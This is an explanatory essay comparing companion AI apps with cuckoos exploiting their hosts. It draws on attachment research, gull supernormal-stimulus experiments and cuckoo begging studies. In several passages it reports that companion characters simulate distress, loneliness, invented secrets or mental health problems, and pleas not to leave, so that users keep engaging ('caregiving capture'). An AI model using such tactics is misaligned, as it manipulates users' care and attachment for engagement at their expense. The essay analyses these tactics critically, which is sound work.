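# Companion AI and the exploitation of human attachment, compared with cuckoos and their hosts

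## What companion AI, attachment and brood parasitism are

Companion AI is any conversational system built or used for an ongoing emotional relationship rather than for tasks. The user talks to a persistent character, sometimes for years, and may treat it as a friend, partner or confidant. Some of these characters also express need, affection or distress, which gives the user a reason to keep talking. In a comparable arrangement among birds, the common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other species, which raise the chicks. The comparison raises the question of whether companion AI exploits evolved human responses as the cuckoo chick exploits the birds that feed it, and what protects people if it does.

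### Products and their users

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define companion AI. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, limits the term to systems that are designed to sustain a long-term bond, respond with empathy rather than neutrally, and have no particular task to finish. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended. Under their definition, a general assistant such as ChatGPT becomes a companion when someone relies on it for companionship.

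Two American states define companion AI in law, and *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares their definitions. California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot by capability, as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's definition, in force since November 2025, depends on whether a system keeps information between sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and carries on a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exempt customer service bots.

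A dedicated companion app combines a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, with a persona, a store of earlier conversations and human-like cues. According to court papers from December 2024 that Rijo cites, the cues used by the company Character.AI included typing indicators, hesitations such as "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a reply, none of which improves the answer.

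People confided in chatbots long before the technology was sophisticated. Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. It mostly turned users' sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might, yet users opened up to it, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as an empathetic chatbot and spun it out as a separate business in 2020. Luka, whose founder had trained a model on a dead friend's messages, launched Replika in 2017. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. It lets users write their own characters and hosted more than eighteen million by May 2026. The Chinese company MiniMax runs a character app called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad.

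User numbers for these products come mostly from the companies, which do not all count the same thing. In its Hong Kong stock listing document, MiniMax counts the devices on which someone opened the app during a month, and warns that one person may hold several accounts. XiaoIce's operator has never had its very large figure audited. De Freitas gives 28 million active users for Character.AI without a date; the figure below is lower and has a date.

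| Product | Users | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | over 20 million a month | May 2026 | Rijo |
| Talkie/Xingye | 20.1 million a month on average | January to September 2025 | MiniMax |
| XiaoIce | about 660 million in all, unaudited | not stated | Rijo |
| Chai | 4 million | not stated | De Freitas |
| Replika | 2.5 million | not stated | De Freitas |

Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025, though the top 10% took 89% of the money.

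General assistants reach far more people. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT passed one billion monthly app users in June 2026, as reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Only a small share of them use it for company, but that is still a large number of people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Of all adults surveyed, 44% used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. Among adults under 30, one in five reported getting emotional support from chatbots, according to a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

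The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran in May, gives a much higher figure, 27% of American adults online. The gap is mostly due to the survey's definition, which included everyone who had used an AI model in the past six months for any of seven personal purposes. The most common was amusement, which two thirds of the group named. A fifth had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's 4% for companionship. Within the group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, so Americans who talk to AI for company probably do so more often with a general assistant than with a dedicated app.

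Teenagers report more contact. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media. In spring 2025, 72% of them had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. Here too, some of the contact was probably with general assistants, since more teenagers used ChatGPT (59%) than Character.AI (9%) in a Pew survey described in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

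### The attachment system and the caregiving system

The attachment system is the evolved motivation to seek closeness and comfort from a particular figure when distressed. Psychologists first described it in infants and their caregivers and later extended it to bonds in adult life. People also form attachments to celebrities who have never heard of them, and to objects, and they do so more readily when those close to them have failed to provide security. De Freitas lists four established markers of an attachment:

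- Proximity maintenance: the person wants to stay close to the figure, physically or psychologically, and arranges life accordingly.
- Separation distress: a long absence or loss of the figure brings sadness, grief and a longing to have the relationship back.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the figure for comfort in moments of distress.
- Secure base: confidence in the figure frees the person to explore, pursue goals and manage alone.

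A toddler in a playground can show all four within an hour. The child keeps checking where the parent is, cries if the parent walks off, runs back after a fall, and feels safe enough to climb things the rest of the time because the parent is there.

De Freitas argues that users of companion AI show the same four markers, but his evidence is uneven. For proximity maintenance, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, some of whom kept it open while they worked. He considers the claim that companion AI serves as a secure base the most tentative.

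The caregiving system is the evolved motivation to protect and comfort others who seem distressed or dependent. It is separate from the attachment system, but the two work together between parent and child. A frightened child seeks comfort, and its crying makes the parent want to give it. Celebrities and treasured objects can become attachment figures without appearing to need anything from the person attached to them. Pets and other people do appear to need things, and De Freitas argues that companion AI does too. He proposes the term "caregiving capture" to describe how an app can keep users by simulating distress, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone.

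The two systems are hard to tell apart from outside. A user who stays in a conversation for comfort may produce the same usage statistics as one who feels too guilty to leave, but only the first gets the benefit that attachment serves to provide.

### A cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest

A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its young for another species to raise, and the animal that raises them is its host. The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, and the reed warbler, a small songbird, is one of its hosts. The zoologist Nicholas Davies studied the two species for years using model eggs and stuffed cuckoos. The sequence of events below follows his review, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999).

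A female cuckoo tends to favour one host species and lays about eight eggs a season, which more or less match that host's eggs. She visits a warbler's nest late in the afternoon, during the days when the warbler is laying her own clutch, which averages four eggs. In under ten seconds, she removes one warbler egg, lays one of her own in its place and leaves.

During this egg stage, the warblers can still save their brood if they recognise the foreign egg and remove it. They are more likely to reject an egg that looks unlike their own, so a close match helps the cuckoo's egg survive. A close match can also lead the warblers to throw out one of their own eggs by mistake.

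The cuckoo egg needs about a day less incubation than the warblers' eggs and hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the warblers' eggs and any hatched chicks out of the nest, so the warblers lose their whole brood. They then feed the cuckoo for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves. Its rapid begging call prompts them to feed it, and it grows to six times their weight.

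### The argument in steps

The case for treating companion AI as something like a cuckoo can be set out as an argument:

1. Animals and people give care in response to cues, such as a cry or an open mouth, because they cannot observe need directly.
2. Something can produce those cues without having the need that they normally signal.
3. A system rewarded for engagement, meaning for how often and how long people use it, will find such cues, as natural selection found them for the cuckoo.
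4. Defences against false cues are costly, since a suspicious carer will sometimes turn away a genuine dependant, and they are slow to appear.
5. Users of companion AI are therefore poorly protected.

The following sections test each step, some of which are more secure than others. Few people would dispute the second, since a program needs no feelings to print the words "don't go". The third depends on what companies reward. Knox and colleagues note that XiaoIce's makers optimised it explicitly for engagement, and the business model of other apps gives their makers a reason to do the same. Rijo cites a market estimate that fewer than 5% of companion-app users pay for a subscription, which leaves advertising to make up the difference. At Talkie/Xingye, advertising brought in about three fifths of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax's own accounts. An app funded by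 advertising earns more when people use it for longer. This establishes a motive, but it doesn't show whether the products have come to send false signals of need.

The difference between birds and people matters most at the fourth step. A warbler has only the defences its species has evolved and whatever flexibility it has in using them. People can also reason about what they are dealing with, warn each other and pass laws.

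Exploitation also implies a loss, and none of the five steps includes one. The warblers clearly lose, because a nest in which the cuckoo hatches produces none of their own young. A person who talks to Replika may feel comforted afterwards, and researchers would have to study users to find out whether they end up worse off.

A cuckoo egg succeeds by disguise, whereas users of a companion app usually know that it is a machine. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked people to describe their relationship with AI in their own words, the most common theme was that AI is just a tool. One respondent who saw some likeness to friendship added that AI does not care about its users, "though it is good at making me feel like it does". Knox and colleagues reprint a post by a Replika user who called the companion "a program, a machine" but also worried about how the companion would manage if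 their conversations ever had to stop.

The cuckoo chick is therefore the closer parallel. Warblers feed it even though it looks nothing like their own young, with a much brighter red mouth and a body that soon outgrows theirs. Davies wrote in 1999 that even hosts which throw out odd eggs never reject the common cuckoo's chick. The parallel is limited because the warblers may simply accept whatever chick is in their nest, while the Replika user knew they were talking to a machine and cared anyway. A single post cannot show how common that is, but users in that position learn nothing new from a notice that reads "you are talking to an AI".

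## Why an exaggerated signal can outdo the real one

Reed warblers feed the cuckoo's chick, odd as it is, perhaps because its signals are stronger than those of an ordinary brood. Biologists call an artificial or exaggerated signal a supernormal stimulus when it draws a stronger response than the natural signal the response evolved for. Much of the classic evidence comes from studies of gulls, which show what kind of evidence would justify applying the term to companion AI.

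### Gull chicks and model bills

An animal's inborn responses often depend on a small part of what it can see. The biologist Niko Tinbergen called these parts "sign stimuli" and collected examples from several species in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948). Robins holding a territory attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was brown. Male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with the swollen belly of an egg-laden female but took little notice of a real dead stickleback with a normal belly.

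Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at a red patch near the tip of the parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. The ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered two young chicks a choice of stuffed gull heads. They pecked 66 times at the head with the natural red patch and 26 times at one whose patch he had painted yellow.

In work published in 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands painted around it near the tip, even though it hardly resembled a head.

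Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this difference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) did with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. In one experiment, 22 incubator-hatched chicks each saw an ordinary model head, the rod, and four heads that each had one of the rod's features.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
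| Head with a thinner bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a longer bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

The rod doubled the rate of pecking, and the stripes contributed most. Ross-Smith added up the small gains from the four separate features and got 10.95 pecks, close to the 10.5 extra pecks the rod drew compared with the ordinary head. The chicks seem to have added up cues instead of comparing each object with an inborn picture of a parent.

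The size of the effect depends on the test. In another of Ross-Smith's experiments, the rod drew 21.7 pecks against 17.1 for the ordinary head. In a third, most of the other models had three of the rod's four features, and the ordinary head did nearly as well as the rod (20.1 against 22.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Ross-Smith suggests that the attractive models had made the chicks peck more in general. Exaggeration also has a limit. Rods between 3 and 4.5 millimetres thick drew about 18.6 pecks, while a 12-millimetre rod drew only 15.7.

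Tinbergen's published accounts of his gull experiments differ from his original data on the colour of the patch. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared the accounts with the data sheets, which had stayed at Leiden University, according to a blog post by his former doctoral student Machteld (2013). In the original counts, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed his own procedure, because he had presented the red model more often than any other, and he later adjusted the figures. Over successive publications, he came to describe an experiment he had never carried out, in which the chicks saw every model equally often.

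ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it again failed to come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red won and the order of the rest stayed the same. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he had not measured what he later reported. The episode leaves the result with the rod untouched, since that came from different experiments and Ross-Smith found it independently.

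In the replication, chicks also lost interest in the red patch disproportionately when they saw it more often. A preference measured over a few minutes may therefore be a poor predictor of responses after many repetitions, which matters for products that people use for months or years.

### Gulls and model eggs

Adult gulls can prefer an imitation too. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, and his colleague Rudolf Drent studied how herring gulls recognise their eggs. Their Groningen group worked over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999) in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. The researchers offered incubating gulls two model eggs at a time, varying one property to see which egg the bird favoured. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs for such tests and took them to a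 colony on the island of Terschelling.

Davies reports that Baerends and Drent could make an egg that the gulls found more attractive than their own by making it slightly larger and more finely speckled. According to the Groningen account, the gulls did prefer larger eggs but cared little about spots or colour. They did not retrieve flat eggs and had little interest in square ones, but they worked hard to retrieve a big egg once its corners were rounded. Apparently, the gulls responded only to objects that were roughly egg-shaped, and among those they preferred the bigger ones.

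Cuckoo eggs tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs. Davies suggests that a perfect match may not always be best for the cuckoo, since hosts might prefer an egg that slightly exaggerates the features of their own.

### How training can move the preference

Animals can also learn to prefer an exaggerated signal, an effect psychologists call peak shift. It occurs when an animal learns to respond to one stimulus but not to another that closely resembles it.

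Suppose a researcher feeds a rat for pressing a lever when it hears a tone of 1000 hertz, but not when the tone is 950 hertz. The rat becomes inclined to press at 1000 hertz and disinclined to press at 950 hertz, and each tendency extends more weakly to similar pitches. In the traditional explanation, the rat's behaviour at any pitch depends on the first tendency minus the second. The invented numbers below show how the subtraction works.

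| Tone (hertz) | Tendency to press | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 68 | none |
| 950 (no food) | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| 1000 (food) | 100 | 68 | 32 |
| 1050 | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| 1100 | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| 1150 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The rat presses most at 1050 hertz, although it has never received food for pressing at that tone. From 1000 to 1050 hertz, its tendency to press falls by 15, but its tendency to hold back falls by 28, so the net response rises. If the unrewarded tone in training had been 500 hertz, the tendency to hold back would have faded out well below 1000 hertz, and the peak would have stayed at the rewarded tone, 1000 hertz.

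Hanson demonstrated the effect in pigeons in 1959. He rewarded them for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one of 555, and they later pecked most at about 540. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe the resulting preference as directional but limited. That description also fits the gull chicks' responses to rods of different thickness.

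Subtraction does not explain everything. In the table, no response exceeds the original 100, but real animals can respond more strongly to the shifted stimulus than they did to the rewarded one before the contrast training. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, chicks showed a smaller shift after learning a fine distinction between colours than after a coarse one, the reverse of what some theories predict. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* derives peak shift from how animals perceive stimuli, without interacting gradients. The shift is well established, whichever account of its cause is right.

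### Why natural selection leaves such preferences in place

A newly hatched chick has had no training, but natural selection can have a similar effect, as the psychologist John Staddon argued in 1975. A gull's ancestors would have met pebbles and other small round things that were not worth sitting on, and birds that ignored them did better. They never met an egg twice the normal size, so a gull that would have preferred one was at no disadvantage, and selection could not remove the preference. The harmful mistakes all involved objects smaller than a real egg, just as the unrewarded tone lies on one side of the rewarded one.

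*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. It found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. The patterns were largely the same whether the animals had learned the response or inherited it. Responses depended more on how the stimulus was changed. When experimenters increased its intensity, responses often kept rising well beyond the familiar level. When they rearranged it without adding to it, as in a change of hue, the strongest response was to a version close to the familiar one, and was not much stronger than the response to the familiar version itself.

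The white stripes on the rod fit Staddon's argument. Ross-Smith points out that no gull species has such stripes on its bill, so chicks could have carried an unused liking for them for a very long time. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought instead that the rod resembled the parent's bill seen from below, which makes the red patch look longer. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of that view, and it drew no more pecks than the ordinary head.

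Ross-Smith prefers a third possibility, that the rod looks like food. Parents bring young chicks reddish, segmented worms, and the rod is thin, red and ringed. In earlier work by Conover and Miller, chicks called to models that resembled a parent's head but stayed almost silent while pecking vigorously at rods. If the chicks took the rod for a worm, they were not responding to it as an exaggerated parent. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of the nervous system, so the explanation for this famous supernormal stimulus remains open.

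Real signals also have limits that a painted rod does not. The pigments in a gull's red spot come from its diet, and a mate can learn something about the bird's condition from the spot. Ross-Smith suggests a bill that provoked frantic pecking might waste a chick's energy and distract it from the food.

Staddon's argument applies only while the exaggerated signal is rare. If a parasite makes it common, responding to it lowers the host's fitness, and selection can begin to act against the response.

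### What makes people want to care for a baby

Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that sign stimuli also trigger human care. His infant schema is a set of features typical of babies, including a large head, a high, bulging forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and short, thick limbs. Lorenz thought these features prompt adults to protect and look after whatever has them, and pointed out that dolls and some animals have them too.

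For decades the evidence came mostly from drawings, or from comparing babies who differed in many ways at once. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults*, altered photographs of real infants to make two versions of each, one with a rounder face and higher forehead and one with a narrower face and lower forehead. They asked 122 students how cute each baby was and how much they wanted to take care of it. The students rated the more infantile versions higher on each question than both the less infantile versions and the untouched photographs.

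The design is close to that of the gull experiments, and the exaggerated signal outdid the original. The altered pictures still looked like ordinary portraits, so the experiment does not show that an artificial face could beat every real baby's. The students also only reported a wish to give care, which takes no effort, whereas the gulls actually retrieved the giant eggs.

The infant schema is visual, but many conversations with companion AI are text only. An app with a big-eyed cartoon character could use the schema directly. A text-only companion would have to use other cues of need, such as saying that it is lonely or frightened, and the experiments on faces do not show how people respond to those cues.

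### Pets and the argument that they are parasites

Pets trigger some of the same responses as infants. Borgi and colleagues (2014) altered human, dog and cat faces much as the infant photographs had been altered, and children aged three to six found the more infantile versions cuter. Stoeckel and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 14 mothers while they looked at pictures of their own child and dog. Both sets of pictures activated a common network of regions involved in emotion, reward and attachment, but one midbrain area associated with reward responded only to the child.

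The psychologist John Archer drew a stronger conclusion in *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997). Owners give food, money and time to an animal that will never carry their genes, which is puzzling if evolution shaped their behaviour. Archer argued that pets manipulate responses that evolved for human relationships, especially the one between parent and child, and so resemble social parasites such as the cuckoo.

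He thought that this happens in two stages. Infantile features first attract people to the animal, and owners then keep getting satisfaction from the relationship because they credit the pet with human thoughts and feelings. He added that some people get more satisfaction from a pet than from other people because its affection seems unconditional. Much of this could also be said of companion AIs such as Replika.

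Critics have questioned whether pets are parasites. Dogs have guarded and hunted for their owners and cats have killed mice, so for most of their history both species may have given their owners as much as they took. James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, has stressed the social support that owners get from pets, which would make the arrangement closer to a partnership. The psychologist Harold Herzog has emphasised culture. Societies differ greatly in which animals they keep and how they treat them, and an inborn response to infantile features cannot explain these differences by itself.

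Evidence that pets benefit their owners counts against calling them parasites, but it is compatible with Archer's account of how they win care, since an animal could trigger a parental response and still leave its owner better off. To call pets parasites, one would have to show that keeping them reduces owners' evolutionary fitness, for example by leading them to raise fewer children, and that is much harder to measure than a brain response.

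Exaggeration can also arise without anyone intending to exploit people, as it has in pets. Breeders have given some dogs, such as the pug, very flat faces and large eyes, partly because individual buyers chose the puppies they found more appealing.

### Whether companion AI is a supernormal stimulus

Popular writers often describe AI companions as supernormal stimuli. In *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra argues that they are because they offer unconditional regard, endless patience and perfect attention without the friction of a real relationship. As evidence, Mishra cites reports of how Character.AI's characters behave, such as sharing supposed secrets and invented mental health problems to create closeness. These reports describe the signals the characters send, but they do not show that people respond to them more strongly than they would to a friend.

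The term "supernormal stimulus" has become very loose. In The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*, it covers sugary drinks, television and the violence of the last century's wars. Used this way, it means little more than that something modern is very appealing. *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch* (Lim, Yong and Tan, 2025) uses a broader concept, evolutionary mismatch, which suits this loose claim better. A mismatch arises when motives that evolved in one environment operate in another, with good or bad results. Companion AI can be a mismatch even if nobody prefers it to a person.

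Experiments could test the strict claim. Researchers would vary one cue in steps, such as how warmly a companion greets the user or how much distress it expresses at a goodbye, while holding everything else about the companion constant. They would then see whether attachment or the wish to give care rises with the cue. One experiment has varied how relationship-seeking an AI is, which is the right kind of design. If Ghirlanda and Enquist's distinction carries over to conversation, more frequent or more abundant attention should strengthen responses more than a change of style would.

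People may respond more to a warmer program and still respond most to a person, so a graded response would not be enough to show that a companion outdoes the real signal. The gull chicks pecked at the rod more than at a model of their parent. The equivalent here would be a stronger response to the companion than to a real person in the same situation. People may prefer a companion that answers at three in the morning simply because everyone else is asleep, which would reflect its availability rather than an exaggerated signal. A fair test would make the person just as easy to reach.

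Researchers would also have to measure the right response, since the gull chicks, for example, may have taken the rod for a worm. Hours of use could reflect attachment or just amusement, which was the most common personal use of AI in Elon University's survey. Better measures would include whom people turn to when they are upset, how they react to losing the companion, and what they will give up to relieve its apparent distress. Trials that track loneliness before and after use test whether a companion comforts people, which it can do without outdoing a friend.

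Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) compared AI with people directly in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*. Participants described a situation they were in and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by humans, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The finding that the words alone could outdo a human's gives the strict claim limited support. However, the human replies came from strangers, each exchange was brief, and feeling heard is not attachment. The effect of the label also sets people apart from the gull chicks, which pecked hardest at an object that barely resembled a gull.

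The strict claim is therefore plausible for some cues, but these findings do not establish it for attachment or address care for an AI that seems distressed. This uncertainty matters less to the cuckoo argument than it might seem, because a false signal can exploit someone without being supernormal. A program's plea to stay might move its user half as much as a friend's would and still keep them talking, particularly if the program can easily repeat it every evening.

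## How a cuckoo chick gets its hosts to feed it

A cuckoo first has to get its egg past the hosts' defences, and its chick then has to get enough food from them. Nicholas Davies calls adaptations to the first problem trickery and adaptations to the second tuning. The matching egg and the ten-second visit to the nest are trickery. Begging is mostly tuning, because reed warblers accept almost any chick in their nest, but the chick has to fit the rules by which they decide how much food to bring.

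A call like that of the hosts' own chicks might stop the hosts from rejecting the cuckoo or make them feed it more, and the two effects can be hard to tell apart. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* that they may be equivalent for the parasite. Davies himself described the begging call as "vocal trickery" in 1999. The distinction is still useful for companion AI, because trickery no longer matters for users who know that it is a program.

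### Why size is not enough

A common cuckoo chick is alone in the nest but needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers, and its warbler hosts bring it about that much. In the 1990s Rebecca Kilner, who had studied begging in canaries for her doctorate, joined Davies and David Noble to find out whether the chick had a special trick or used the rules by which nestlings and parents already communicate. "It turns out they just tap into the existing rules," she told Sridhar (2017) in an interview published as *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*.

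A cuckoo chick's size alone does not explain how often its hosts feed it. In work published in 1998, Davies, Kilner and Noble replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks less often than they fed a cuckoo, and only about as often as they fed a single chick of their own.

The chicks differed greatly in how fast they called.

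| Caller | Begging calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | about 0.3 |
| One blackbird or song thrush chick | about 1 |
| A whole brood of reed warblers | about 3.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | about 5.6 |

A single cuckoo call resembles a single warbler call, but the cuckoo repeats it so quickly that it sounds like several hungry chicks. When the researchers then played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood had the same effect.

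To check whether the loudspeaker had worked just by adding noise, the researchers played different recordings at nests where warblers were raising their own young. The parents brought more food when they heard the calls of a cuckoo chick or a whole brood, but not when they heard those of a single warbler chick. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the call controls how much food the hosts bring, and that it works because it sounds like a brood.

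### How hosts combine what they see and hear

According to Davies, reed warblers set their feeding rate by both sight and sound. A cuckoo chick shows them only one open mouth, compared with about four in a normal brood. He suggests that the chick's rapid call makes up for the difference.

Rough arithmetic shows how plenty of one cue could make up for a shortage of another. Compared with a brood of four, a cuckoo has three fewer gapes but gives two more calls per second. The warblers feed both about equally, so if they add the two cues together, two extra calls per second must be worth three gapes. If a gape counts for 2 points and each call per second for 3, the brood and the cuckoo both score 18.8. A lone blackbird chick scores 5, so it would get just over a quarter as much food as the cuckoo. Real warblers may not add the cues this way, and the calculation leaves out the larger size of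 a cuckoo's mouth.

In their 1999 paper, Kilner, Noble and Davies estimated how begging changes with a chick's need and, separately, how the parents' feeding changes with begging. Combining the two relationships should have shown whether parents bring exactly as much food as the chicks demand, but they are in different units. When Sridhar asked Kilner about this years later, she still saw no way to combine them.

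The cuckoo imitates a brood rather than one very hungry chick, probably because a parent gains less from each extra meal it gives to the same chick. Once a chick has enough, more food does little for its survival, so parents have had no reason to evolve a stronger response to one chick's begging than the hungriest chick would need. Four chicks can make good use of much more food, so parents will work harder for a cuckoo that sounds like four chicks than for one that sounds like a single chick, however hungry.

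The hosts' own chicks do not call this fast, perhaps because they would benefit less. A warbler chick that called like a cuckoo would make all the effort but lose much of the extra food to its siblings, whereas the lone cuckoo gets all of it. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) add that brood parasites in general are unrelated to the adults that feed them, and usually to their nestmates. An ordinary chick that takes too much harms its own relatives. Parasites lack this reason to hold back, which may affect how honest their begging is.

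Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, which Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda studied in Japan, makes up for its single gape with a patch of bare skin of the same colour on each wing. *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014) describes how the chick displays these patches beside its open mouth, so that its hosts seem to face several hungry chicks. Kilner told Sridhar that this chick has the same handicap as the common cuckoo and has evolved a different signal to overcome it.

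The two solutions suggest that natural selection can reach the same result through whichever of the hosts' senses is available. A companion app that communicates only in text also lacks most of the cues a person gives, such as a face, a voice and touch. If people combine cues as warblers do, frequent messages might make up for some of the missing ones, although no experiment on birds has shown this.

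### How hosts can shape the call

The common cuckoo's rapid call could have evolved over many generations. In some other cuckoos, the chick's call changes within a few days, depending on which species is feeding it.

Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, usually lays in the nests of the superb fairy-wren, and its newly hatched chicks call much like fairy-wren chicks. In a study published in 2008, Naomi Langmore and her colleagues moved some of these chicks to the nests of another small bird, the buff-rumped thornbill. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes how the chicks' calls first became more variable. Over the following days, the calls changed in length and pitch range until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks.

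The cuckoos could not have copied these calls, because there were no thornbill chicks in the nest. Most likely, the foster parents trained them by accident. A chick tries out different calls, and the adults bring more food after the ones that sound most like their own young. The chick repeats the calls that bring food, so its begging gradually becomes more like a thornbill chick's. Psychologists call this operant learning, in which an animal's behaviour changes according to the rewards that follow it.

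Other evidence makes it plausible that feeding by hosts shapes a bronze-cuckoo chick's call. In laboratory experiments reviewed by ten Cate, researchers gave budgerigars food whenever their calls came closer to a target sound. The calls moved towards the target even though the birds never heard it from the researchers. Joah Madden and Davies showed in 2006 that hosts of the common cuckoo bring food at different rates in response to different begging calls, so hosts can provide the uneven rewards that such learning needs. These studies did not directly observe a bronze-cuckoo's call changing in response to feeding, and ten Cate says only that feeding by the hosts is the most likely cause.

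A bronze-cuckoo chick's matching call may also protect it from being abandoned. Superb fairy-wrens abandon some cuckoo chicks, and the sound of the chick is one of the cues they use. Feeney and colleagues therefore say that, over a few days, chicks may settle on a call because it brings the most food, because it helps them avoid rejection, or both.

Not every cuckoo adjusts its call like this. When researchers moved great spotted cuckoo chicks between hosts, the number of notes in each call varied somewhat with the host, but the pitch and timing did not become more like those of the hosts' own chicks. Ten Cate suggests that flexible calls may be more common in cuckoos that use many hosts, but says too few species have been studied to be sure.

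Studies disagree about whether common cuckoo chicks match their begging calls to their hosts, and about which features of the call vary. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the begging calls of four host species with those of the cuckoos that specialise in them. The structure of the notes differed between the hosts but not between the cuckoos, so the cuckoos were not matching it. *Nestlings of the common cuckoo do not mimic begging calls* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for cuckoos raised by two related warblers living in the same area. Madden and Davies, however, found that calls did differ between cuckoos raised by different hosts, and that the difference developed through experience. The common cuckoo's call probably works mainly because it sounds like a brood of small birds in general, with only limited adjustment to the particular host.

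A young cuckoo's mimicry of its hosts' young may sometimes have little to do with food. Redondo and colleagues recorded young Levaillant's cuckoos in West Africa after they had left the nest, while groups of babblers were still feeding them. They separated the calls given during feeding from those given at other times. Among cuckoos raised by brown babblers, 91% of the calls given between feeds were closer to the calls of young brown babblers than to those of other hosts' young. The calls given during feeding showed no such match. Babblers sometimes attack young cuckoos, and Redondo and colleagues suggest that the matching calls help the cuckoo stay accepted in the group.

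Bronze-cuckoos are the closest biological parallel to an AI system trained on its users' responses. The chick only has to vary its behaviour and keep whatever brings a reward. It doesn't need to know what a thornbill is or why one call works better than another, and the adults that reward it need not notice that they are teaching it. The resulting signal can closely match what the carer responds to, although neither side designed it.

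### Whether the signals are exaggerated

Biologists have often treated the cuckoo chick as a supernormal stimulus, and its bright red gape was an obvious candidate. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the gapes of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, three species that cuckoos often use as hosts. The parents gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the others. The most striking difference between the cuckoo's mouth and those of the hosts' chicks therefore doesn't seem to bring it extra food, at least from these hosts.

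The amount of food is also evidence against a supernormal effect. Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo about as much food as they bring an average brood, although they can work harder for a while if researchers add extra chicks to the nest. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might lose by pushing them to their limit, because it would then depend on a feeding rate they could not sustain. Much of the chick's gain comes from being fed for longer than the warblers would feed a brood of their own.

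In some other hosts, however, a parasite's intense begging makes the parents bring more food than they would for a normal brood, and parents that work this hard may be less likely to survive to another breeding season. Kilner still thought in 2016 that parasites rarely get as much food as one might expect, because a lone chick struggles to stimulate enough feeding and one with nestmates loses food to them.

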